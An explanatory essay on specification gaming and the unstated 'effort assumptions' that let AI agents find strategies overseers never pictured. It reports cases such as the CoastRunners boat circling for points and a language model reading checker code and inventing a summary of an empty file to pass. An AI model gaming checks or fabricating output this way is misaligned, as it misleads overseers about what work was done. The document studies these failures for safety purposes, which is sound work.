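# Unstated assumptions about what an AI agent will bother to try

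## Specifications, search and the strategies nobody ruled out

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions to reach a goal, observes the results and acts again. It may steer a boat in a video game, move a robot arm, or read files and run commands on a computer. Its specification is everything that tells it what counts as success and what is off limits, which may include a scoring rule, tests, written instructions and prohibitions. An overseer is a person or team that writes the specification, judges the results, or does both.

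Overseers fail to rule out some strategies that a person would find too tedious, too odd or too unlikely to work, because they don't expect anyone to try them. An agent that can easily make thousands of attempts may try them anyway.

### What a specification consists of

For an agent that learns by trial and error, the core of the specification is a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to increase the total reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which actions to take. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. If the reward instead depends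 on how little clutter is visible, the robot can earn a high reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the task specification, because the same reward can produce good behaviour in one environment and nonsense in another.

A language-model agent, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs programs, gets much of its specification in words. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each carry a level of authority, and that when they conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. The company also expects the model to fill in details that an instruction leaves open, while keeping side effects under control. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI,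 2025) shows how this can go wrong with the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It advises the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when in doubt.

Rewards matter for these agents too, because developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, especially mathematics and code. A language-model agent is therefore trained on one specification and given another in use.

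Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Here, "specification" on its own means the design specification, the only one of the three that the agent receives.

### Search, and what it finds

Search means generating many candidate strategies and keeping those that score best. Reinforcement learning is a form of search in which the learner tries new actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring more reward. A language-model agent also searches when it writes a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and writes another. In both cases, strategies are selected only by their score, so it makes no difference whether a strategy is boring, undignified or embarrassing unless someone has included that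 in the score.

People often want an agent to find strategies they didn't anticipate. In 2016, in the second game of its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a pattern that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Some players watching thought the operator had made a mistake, but move 37 helped AlphaGo win the game. David Silver of DeepMind, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says such moves are learned through many "micro discoveries", each a small change that happened to work.

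The same process also produces specification gaming, which means scoring well by the specification in a way its designers did not intend. Many researchers call it reward hacking, though some keep that name for what happens during training. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues place this result and AlphaGo's Move 37 on one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good surprises from the bad. The two cases differ in how well the specification matches the goal. Go players define success as winning, so they welcome any legal way of doing it, whereas the height of the block's bottom face was only a proxy for stacking.

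They also point out that a small mistake in a specification may do no harm while the learning algorithm is too weak to find the intricate solution that exploits it, but a better algorithm does find that solution.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers some evidence for this in language models. It describes eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, the model has to summarise articles from text files, but one file is empty, and the prompt reveals that the checking code looks only for an answer to every item in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary of the missing article. All the frontier models tested, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, gamed the specification at least some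 of the time in most settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase comes from greater competence, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything. This is consistent with the argument here, because a gap in a specification has no effect until an agent is able to reach it.

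### The boat that would not finish the race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress around the course, and the agent's reward was the score.

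The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could keep turning in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without needing to finish the course, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

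Suppose, as a simplification, that the course has N targets worth r points each and that a racer hits each one once. Finishing then earns at most Nr points. A boat that circles through three reappearing targets every T seconds earns 3r points per lap for as long as the game runs, so circling earns more than racing once the run lasts longer than NT/3 seconds. In a run that long, an agent that maximises total reward will circle without any malfunction in its algorithm.

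The designers said they had assumed that the score "would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race". That assumption contains several others. The targets lie along the route, so collecting them should mean travelling the route, but this fails if the targets reappear and three of them are close enough together to circle. Even then, the assumption holds up well enough as long as whoever is steering would rather race than circle a lagoon indefinitely.

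Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and it is well established that shaping rewards can change which policy is best. This describes how the points worked but not where they came from. The researchers used the game's own score, which Dharna and colleagues note was the convention, rather than adding points to guide the agent. Dharna and colleagues draw a different lesson, which seems better. The same reward would probably have produced a boat that raced if the targets had been placed slightly differently or there had been no lagoon, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the reward function alone.

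The score had worked well enough for the human players its makers had in mind. The first remedy OpenAI listed was to have the agent imitate human players, because the vast majority of them would try to complete the course. This was an expectation rather than a measurement, but it is hard to doubt.

### Why contracts have the same gaps and cause less trouble

Lawyers and economists have studied a human version of this problem for decades. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the human and machine versions, using the boat as one of their examples. When one person (the principal) hires another (the agent, in the older sense of someone who acts for another), the ideal would be a complete contingent contract. It would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and courts could enforce all of it.

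Nobody writes contracts that cover every circumstance. The parties cannot foresee them all, and drafting terms for the unlikely ones takes more effort than it seems worth. Some facts matter but no court could verify them. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge settle the point later, when more is known. Even a contract that looks complete usually is not. If a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, neither side means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

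Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that nearly every reason contracts are incomplete has a counterpart in reward design. Designers do not think of everything, engineering time is expensive, and nobody knows how to implement some rewards. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that it is a mistake to treat each one as a blunder.

Yet people buy and sell peas without much trouble. Contracts between people work because law and custom supply implied terms, which are unwritten obligations that bind both sides. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and someone later puts a vase of water in its path. The robot goes straight through the vase because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid by the box, under a contract that didn't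 mention vases, would walk around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job or get a bad name, and she would probably feel ashamed. She also knows the limits of the implied terms, which don't oblige her to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

A reward function has no such filler by default. It contains only what its designers put there, and no court or custom adds a clause about the vase. Adding "do not disturb things" would not be enough, because the boxes might hold urgently needed medical equipment, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to the people who need the equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that machines will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn, instead of working from a fixed list of its values.

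Language models have read a great deal of what people have written about vases, contracts and shame, so they have knowledge that a reward function lacks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, finds them very good at working out the missing terms of contracts that people have written, which the boat could not do. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls Amodei saying of the boat, "It explains the safety problem", and goes too far in seeing no difference between it and a language model trained on a confusing reward for being helpful. Still, the invented summary of the empty file suggests that models sometimes don't act on what they know. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that telling models outright not to exploit particular features of a setting reduced gaming substantially without ending it, so a rule left unstated can hardly be expected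 to work better.

Under the law of agency, a person who receives an instruction also has implied authority to do whatever is reasonably necessary to carry it out. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare this with the position of an AI system that must act on an imperfectly stated objective.

People exploit gaps too, so the contrast between people and machines should not be overdrawn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the repair shop that pays mechanics per completed repair, which leads the mechanics to talk customers into unnecessary repairs. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing its handler litter. It began hiding the litter and tearing off small pieces to earn a fish for each one. Implied terms narrow the gaps between people but do not close them.

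### Three things a specification can get wrong

A specification can put the wrong value on an outcome. Social media companies trained their recommendation systems to increase engagement, and disinformation turned out to be engaging for some users. The fault lies in what the companies chose to measure. A human editor with the same incentive might well have published the same material.

A specification can also fail to cover a situation. In the hurricane and vase examples, something appears that was absent when the specification was written, and the specification provides no sensible way to handle it.

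Designers can also overlook an action. In CoastRunners, the lagoon and its three targets were there from the start, the environment hadn't changed, and any player could have circled there. The designers left circling out when they pictured what a player might do, so they adopted a specification that was sound only if players behaved as pictured.

This last error has a simple formal description. Let A be all the strategies that the specification allows, C the smaller set that its authors had in mind, and R(s) the score of strategy s. The authors satisfy themselves that the best strategy in C is the one they want. Search, however, looks for the best strategy in A. Because C lies inside A,

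max R(s) over A ≥ max R(s) over C,

and whenever the left side is strictly larger, a thorough enough search ends on a strategy that nobody examined. It may be a Move 37 or it may be a burning boat. The inequality gives no hint which.

Adding prohibitions leaves an agent fewer strategies, but it does not make the remaining ones safe. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that anything which optimises under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what the rules permit. This is provable for linear problems, where if a best solution exists, one lies at a corner of the permitted region. They acknowledge that it does not hold for every problem, and offer a rougher test for the rest: if a profit-maximising company could earn more without some law, it is already operating at that law's limit. Where the people writing the rules forgot to set a limit, the optimum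 can be far from anything they pictured.

Mathematically, the three errors are one, because a reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, so any failure comes down to a wrong number somewhere. The boat's designers gave too much reward for hitting targets and none for finishing. The errors differ in how the number came to be wrong. Designers who weighed an outcome badly can look at it again and correct the weight, but even a careful review of the strategies they considered will not reveal one they never thought of.

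The idea has no settled name. Krakovna and colleagues come close with assumptions that "simply never occurred to the designer", but their example, bugs in traffic software, concerns a fact about the world rather than what an agent will try. Rudner and Toner group unforeseen "decisions or situations" together. Dharna and colleagues use "unarticulated constraint" for physical limits as well as conduct, and contract theorists use "unintended incompleteness", which covers nearly everything. This account draws the idea from these literatures and from the psychology of how options come to mind. It uses "unconsidered strategy" for one that no overseer had in mind when the specification was written, and "effort assumption", coined here, for the unstated belief that nobody will use a strategy because it takes too much effort or is too unlikely to work.

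## How people decide which options to consider

People who write a specification check it against the few strategies that come to mind. Researchers call these options, out of all those available, a consideration set. The term goes back to a 1969 book by John Howard and Jagdish Sheth on how people buy things.

People consider only a few options because weighing up each one takes time. Someone planning dinner could cook thousands of different things but doesn't have time to compare them all. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that generating options is not the same as listing everything one could do, which would include standing on your head, buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight. People start with a handful of options that already look worth doing, rather than working through such a list and crossing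 things out.

People have trouble noticing what their list of options leaves out, because they may remember the options they rejected but can't remember ones that never occurred to them. An overseer who has dealt with all six strategies on her list will feel equally finished whether or not the agent has thousands of others.

### Acts that seem impossible at first

*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports three studies of what people think is possible before they have had time to reflect. In the first, participants read short stories about someone with a problem. Phillips (2017) gives the example of Josh, whose car breaks down near a busy intersection on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether it was possible for Josh to hail a taxi (an ordinary act), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), sell it for a ride to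 the airport (irrational), sneak onto public transportation (immoral) or teleport (physically impossible). There were 144 events in all. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half could reflect first.

People called ordinary acts possible whether they answered quickly or slowly, but they were much more likely to call immoral and irrational acts impossible when they answered quickly. According to Phillips's account in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, people rarely called these acts impossible when they had time to reflect, but did so almost 40% of the time when hurried. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives figures for immoral acts alone: a quarter on reflection and as many as half under time pressure. The figures for quick answers may be compatible, because the effect was weaker for irrational acts, which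 would lower a combined figure. The reports of reflective answers are harder to reconcile, because a quarter is more than "rarely" suggests.

In the second study, participants judged what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. Time pressure similarly moved all these answers closer to answers about what the person ought to do. The third study looked at judgments that depend on what else someone could have done, such as whether a person was forced to act. These judgments followed the quick answers about possibility rather than the reflective ones.

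Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the main effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before data collection begins. They also tried a wartime setting, in which killing combatants is permissible, but it did not change people's answers in the way the researchers expected.

The irrational acts are the most relevant to assumptions about effort. Selling a car for a single ride breaks no rule and requires no luck, but the car is worth far more than the ride to anyone in Josh's position. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a follow-up with 240 actions in 12 stories, includes more acts of this kind. In one story, Emily finds that the birthday cake she has baked for her son's class contains nuts, which one child is allergic to, and an irrational solution is to postpone the party for a month. People who had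 to judge quickly were more likely to say that irrational and improbable acts were not permissible, as if they took an act nobody would choose to be forbidden. Still, the 2017 effect was weaker for irrational acts than for immoral ones, so there is less evidence for the kind of act that matters most here.

When people had more than a second and a half to answer, reflection mostly corrected their first impressions, but the experimenters had already described the odd act to them. Even with a month to write a specification, an overseer has to think of such an act herself.

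People may also be better at imagining misconduct in others than in themselves. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people switch between two ways of thinking. They use one, which morality constrains, for their own actions and for people close to them, and the other to foresee bad behaviour, since it would be dangerous never to expect any. If so, an overseer who thinks of the agent as an opponent might think of more strategies it could try than one who thinks of it as a colleague. Distance alone can't be enough, though, because Josh was a stranger to everyone who judged him.

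### Options that have paid off before

Smaldino and Richerson (2012) note in *The Origins of Options* that most research on decision making gives people a set of options and studies how they choose, without explaining where the options come from. Phillips and Cushman also supplied the options. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) instead let people think of their own in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States, reported in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*.

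Morris and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing an action. A cached value is a stored average of how well the action has turned out in the past, while a context-specific value takes account of the present circumstances. Serving steak might have a high cached value because it has usually gone well, but a low context-specific value tonight because the guest is a vegetarian. Looking up a cached value takes almost no effort, while working out a context-specific one takes some thought. They propose that people use cached values to bring a few candidates to mind, and then choose among them by thinking about the circumstances.

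The first experiment tested this with a situation in which the two values differed. Participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Then they listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the restrictions. Their usual tastes largely shaped which foods came to mind. Of these foods, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, compared with 49% and 33% for suitability. Their final choices fit the restrictions better, with 85% scoring above the midpoint for suitability.

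Food preferences are messy, so other experiments created cached values from scratch. Participants learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The points were irrelevant to this task, and the experimenters told them so. Months with more points still came to mind more often, but points had no detectable influence on which month people chose from those that came to mind. Going by the regression coefficients, each extra point raised the odds that a month came to mind by only 2 or 3 percent. The months with the fewest points were also more likely to come to mind, probably because extremes are memorable.

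An eighth experiment comes closest to an overseer's job. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want someone to cook for them, and others which they would least want. People looking for a bad meal were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than people looking for a good meal were to think of one they disliked. People may know more foods they like than foods they dislike, which could explain part of the gap. A version that used months instead of foods avoids that problem and had results in the same direction, but Morris and colleagues call them preliminary. If the pattern holds for overseers, an overseer told to think of bad strategies will still think of many respectable ones.

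In these studies people typically reported considering between two and four options, and a simulation suggests why so few may be enough. It gives a decision maker 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out how good an action would be in the present circumstances takes 1 unit, and carrying one out takes 25. Examining every action leaves time to carry out the best one only once, while acting on habit alone allows 41 actions but no check on whether the habit fits. Unless past value predicted present value perfectly, the decision maker did best by examining between 2 and 12 actions that had worked well before. A short list is therefore sensible when examining actions takes this much time, but if it took none, the same calculation would favour examining all 1,000.

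Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) built a general theory on findings of this kind in *How we know what not to think*. After reviewing research across the cognitive sciences, they concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, had likewise described the options people think of as a mix of what is likely and what is good. Phillips and colleagues think this bias probably exists to help people make decisions, but also affects other tasks that involve thinking about possible actions. An overseer predicting what an agent will do might therefore consider much the same few options as she would if she were doing the task herself. A strategy that takes ten thousand attempts would seem neither likely nor valuable to her, since she has never seen anyone use it and it would be a poor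 use of her own time.

Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger argue in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve* that people can adjust which options they think about to suit the situation, so practice at looking for bad strategies might reduce the bias. Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) found in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning* that machine planners can overlook options much as people do. An agent may therefore miss some options too, but the overseer's trouble comes from the options that the agent considers and she misses.

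None of these experiments studied people writing specifications. Most participants were online workers choosing dinners and months in half a minute or less. Overseers may have weeks, colleagues and a record of how earlier agents misbehaved, all of which could help them think of more options. Professionals seem unlikely to escape the bias altogether, but nobody has measured how much of it remains.

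### Overlooked, dismissed or judged wrong

Suppose someone tells an agent to get a table at a fully booked restaurant. The agent phones every thirty seconds, all day, until another customer cancels. There are at least three possible reasons why the instructions did not forbid this.

The overseer may never have thought of the agent phoning all day. If so, she can hardly have assumed that it wouldn't. At most she believed something more general, for instance that the agent would do the job roughly as a person would. A general belief like that can be an effort assumption, and it can cover strategies she never pictured. The designers of the CoastRunners agent seem to have been in this position, since nothing in their account suggests that they had pictured the lagoon.

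She may instead have thought of it and decided that nobody would bother. In that case she made an actual assumption, which she could have written down and a colleague could have challenged. It may even have been true of everyone she had ever employed.

She may instead have thought of it and considered it wrong, because it would harass the staff and block the line for other customers. In that case, she assumed the agent would see this too, or at least act as if it did. She was relying on an implied term, like the one that requires a person carrying boxes to walk around the vase, and not on an assumption about effort.

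A strategy is unconsidered, in the sense used here, only if the overseer never thought of it. That overseer needs somebody to suggest it. An overseer who thought of the strategy but dismissed it needs to learn that the thousandth call takes the agent almost no effort. An overseer who thought the strategy was wrong needs to write down the rule she thought too obvious to mention.

The psychology makes these explanations harder to tell apart. If people treat wrong or wasteful acts as impossible by default, an act may fail to come to mind because it is wrong or wasteful. Although this has the same effect as a hidden assumption, it seems more accurate to call it a habit, since the person holds no belief that she could state or defend. The specification looks the same in every case, so what it omits cannot show which explanation is right. Asking the author may not settle the matter either. Morris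 and colleagues warn that memory of a decision can be imperfect, even though they asked people what they had considered only moments earlier.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Decision theorists call the first of these conditions unawareness, and it is hard to fit into their models. A standard model begins with a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. A person knows an event if it is true in every state she considers possible.

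*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid his planned driveway. The example comes from Hart, who wrote about contracts and had made this mistake with his own house. The man doesn't know about the regulation, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know about it, because the question has never occurred to him. Some economists had therefore proposed modeling unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it.

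Suppose Dr Watson is in a house with a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. There may be a human intruder, a dog intruder or no intruder. If the dog barks, Watson knows that the intruder is human. If the cat howls, he knows that it is a dog. If the house is quiet, Holmes would conclude that nobody had come, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three possibilities open.

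In state c, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. The event "Watson does not know that there is a human intruder" consists of b and c, but he also considers state a possible, so he doesn't know that event either. The proposed definition therefore counts him as unaware of the intruder in c and only in c, which means that the event "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is just the state c. Watson never knows that the state is c. Because this is true in all three states, he always knows that he doesn't know it, so the definition counts him as aware of that event. In c, then, the model has Watson unaware of the intruder but aware of being unaware of the intruder.

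Dekel and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. They ask three things of any account of unawareness. Someone who is unaware of an event neither knows it nor knows that she doesn't know it. She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event. And she is also unaware of being unaware of it. Standard models add that everyone knows whatever is true in every state. The argument then takes four steps:

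1. Suppose that someone is unaware of an event E. Then she is also unaware of the event "I am unaware of E". Call this second event U.
2. Since she is unaware of U, she does not know that she doesn't know U.
3. But nobody ever knows U, so "she does not know U" is true in every state.
4. Everyone knows what is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know U, which contradicts step 2.

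Nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. Suppose we relax the last requirement, so that a person need only recognise obvious truths about things she is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains". Then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states for both the analyst's and the person's descriptions of the world. An analyst who includes the driveway regulation in the states therefore also assumes that the builder has it in mind. They suggest adding subjective states, which describe the world as the person sees it and in which some statements are neither true nor false. The builder's picture of his house doesn't include the regulation at all. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a model of this general kind for several people at once. It replaces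 the single set of states with many sets, some of which can describe more than others, so one person's picture of the world can lack things that another's contains.

Some researchers think the standard model can be kept. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the 1998 proof imposes its three conditions in every state, including states included only to describe what someone imagines. They show that unawareness is possible if the conditions need to hold only in states that represent real situations, and they give a three-state model in which it occurs. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, also keeps the standard model but revises the rule that everyone knows whatever is true in every state.

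Fritz and Lederman also distinguish several meanings of "unaware". A person may not be attending to something, or may lack the concepts to think of it at all. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, and no colleague could have reminded her of it. Overseers usually have the concepts they need. The boat's designers knew what a lagoon and a circle were, and one good question might have been enough to make them think of circling.

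### Strategies without a probability

The dispute over models doesn't change the overseer's position. Suppose she expects the agent to book online with probability 0.6, to phone once with probability 0.3 and to join the waiting list with probability 0.1. She has assigned no probability to phoning all day, which is different from assigning it zero, because a zero would be an estimate that a colleague could dispute. If she multiplies each strategy's probability by the harm it would do and adds up the results, the total will leave out phoning all day, but the calculation will look complete because the probabilities add up to 1.

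She can allow for her own ignorance in general terms. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that a person can know she is unaware of something without knowing what it is. She might set aside a probability of 0.05 for "something else", but she can't say how much harm it would do, or write a rule against it that wouldn't also forbid a welcome surprise like AlphaGo's Move 37. She can get a rough idea of how large that probability should be by counting how often earlier agents surprised her, though the count will probably be too low if those agents searched less widely than the new one. Before she can assign a probability to a particular strategy, she has to add it to her list, either by using a structured method for widening the list or by watching an agent use the strategy.

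## Effort as an unwritten constraint

An overseer may think of a strategy and still write no rule against it, because she can't imagine anyone going to the trouble. Whether anyone would depends on the chance p that an attempt succeeds, the value V of success and the cost c of the attempt. An attempt is worth making when

p × V > c.

Suppose a customer buys a $2,000 sofa from a shop that gives no refunds after 30 days. On day 40 she tells an AI agent to ask, honestly and politely, for her money back. The staff rarely make exceptions, so each request has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success and is worth 40 cents on average ($2,000 ÷ 5,000). An hour in the shop's chat queue would cost the customer about $50 of her time, so asking even once isn't worth it for her. A request by the agent costs 5 cents in computing, so it's worth having the agent ask, and ask again when the shop refuses.

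An attempt is worth making when its chance of success, p, is greater than c/V. That threshold is 1 in 40 for the customer and 1 in 40,000 for the agent, so any strategy whose chance of success is between the two is worth trying for the agent but not for the customer.

### What counts as an effort assumption

An effort assumption concerns strategies that a specification leaves open and that would cause trouble if anyone used them. The overseer believes that nobody will, because p × V is less than c for each of them, and she takes her idea of p and c from what she knows of people. She doesn't write the belief down. It is true of people and false of the agent whenever

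c (agent) < p × V < c (person).

For the customer, the belief might be that nobody keeps asking after a few refusals, which is true of almost everyone she has met.

She is most likely to misjudge c, how much the effort of an attempt deters the agent. She can also misjudge p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, if the agent is more persuasive than she is. An agent may not weigh effort at all. If neither its training nor its instructions penalise extra attempts, c is effectively zero, and any strategy with some chance of success is worth trying.

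The 5 cents also doesn't include the attempt's burden on everyone else. If each request takes ten minutes to answer, 5,000 of them will take up 833 hours of the staff's time. A customer asking in person would have to spend hundreds of hours herself to take up that much of the shop's time.

### What 5,000 attempts achieve

If each attempt fails with probability 1 − p and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

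1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the sofa, with every request going ahead:

| Requests | Chance of at least one refund | Cost to the agent's owner | Cost of a person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | $0.05 | $50 |
| 100 | 2% | $5 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 18% | $50 | $50,000 |
| 5,000 | 63% | $250 | $250,000 |
| 15,000 | 95% | $750 | $750,000 |

The 63% in the sofa example applies whenever each attempt has a small probability p of success, because the probability of at least one success in 1/p attempts is about 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718.

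If p is fixed and known, past failures don't matter. The 5,001st request is worth 40 cents, just like the first, so an agent that knew p would keep trying until it succeeded. A person would have taken the failures as a reason to stop long before then.

### When one attempt affects the next

Requests to one shop are not independent, since they all face the same policy, software and manager. Suppose that nine shops in ten have software that can't issue a late refund, and that in the tenth a request succeeds 1 time in 500. The average is still 1 in 5,000, but the customer is dealing with only one shop. The chance that at least one of 5,000 requests succeeds is now about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if they were independent, because success is almost certain if the shop can issue the refund but impossible if it can't.

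*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models that attempt the same problem many times. When success rates vary between problems, putting the average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^n overestimates the share of problems solved at least once in n attempts. As n grows, that share approaches 1 minus the share of problems the model can never solve.

Knowing the correlation between attempts is not enough to find that limit. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) constructs two cases in which an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average and the correlation between attempts is 0.1. In one, success rates vary across problems but none is zero, so enough attempts solve every problem. In the other, each attempt has a 19% chance of success on some problems and no chance on the rest, so the share of problems solved never rises above 53%.

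Measurements on real models show slow growth of this kind. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that, for most tasks and models, the share of solved problems rises with the number of samples according to a form of power law. On any single problem, however, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the difference to the hardest problems. The average across problems follows a power law if and only if the distribution of success rates has a power-law shape near zero. An overseer who knows only the average success rate will therefore tend to overestimate what thousands of attempts can do on a typical task, though not on the particular task where they succeed.

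Each failure is also evidence about p, the chance that a request succeeds. In the example with ten shops, each refusal makes it more likely that the shop can't pay. After about 1,085 refusals, the chance that the next request will succeed has fallen to 1 in 40,000, the agent's break-even point. An agent that weighs its costs sensibly therefore gives up, but only after spending $54 and making over a thousand more requests than most people would.

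Agents can also learn as they go, which the formula leaves out. The model in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* likewise covers only the repetition of a fixed procedure. Suppose only one of 5,000 possible wordings persuades the shop. An agent that picks wordings at random will find it within 5,000 requests 63% of the time. One that crosses off each wording after it fails is certain to find it, after 2,500 requests on average. One that can tell from the replies which wordings came close will need fewer.

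Now suppose 1,000 customers have the same problem and their agents share results. Once one agent finds the wording, the others can use it on their first try. The discovery is then worth up to $2 million, and each attempt at it is worth $400 instead of 40 cents. Since $400 is more than an hour of a person's time costs, effort would not protect the shop from people either, if they pooled what they learned. One enthusiast could do the tedious part and post the answer online. But sharing helps only if the others can copy what worked. If the refund came from a clerk in a generous mood, the other agents have to start from scratch.

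Some strategies have no chance of success. If the software can't issue the refund, p is zero however often the agent asks. With a chance of one in a billion, enough attempts would eventually succeed, but each would be worth only $0.000002, and the agent's costs would have to fall by a factor of 25,000 before trying made sense. An overseer can't easily tell these cases apart by testing. Even if p were 1 in 5,000, 5,000 attempts would all fail 37% of the time.

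An agent also has to recognise when it has succeeded. A refund shows up in the bank account, but a correct answer to a hard question may look just like the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick found that without a reliable checker, generating more answers and taking the most common one stops helping after a few dozen. If the checker is unreliable, an agent that keeps trying until an answer passes can end up with a wrong one most of the time. Suppose a model writes a correct program 1 time in 5,000, and a test accepts 90% of correct programs and 1% of incorrect ones. Fewer than 2% of the programs that pass will be correct.

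### Forecasting what a small test misses

If a strategy works 1 time in 5,000, an overseer who tries it 100 times has a 98% chance of never seeing it work. A test with no successes is therefore weak evidence about a system that will later make millions of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict results at the larger scale from small tests.

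Jones and colleagues begin with a behaviour that a developer wants to prevent and a set of queries that might provoke it. They estimate the probability that each query produces the behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. Ordinary testing takes one answer per query and records whether it shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million will almost always pass such a test, but Jones and colleagues can still use its probability in their analysis.

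They then estimate how high the largest of these probabilities will be in a much bigger set of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima such as record floods, gives reason to expect −log(−log Q(n)) to rise linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 query in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. As the number of queries grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the number of zeros in the denominator falls by a third, from six to four. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third. It therefore forecasts a probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000, although nothing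 in the test came near either figure.

To get the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, they use the repeated-trials formula with a separate probability for each query:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This total can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

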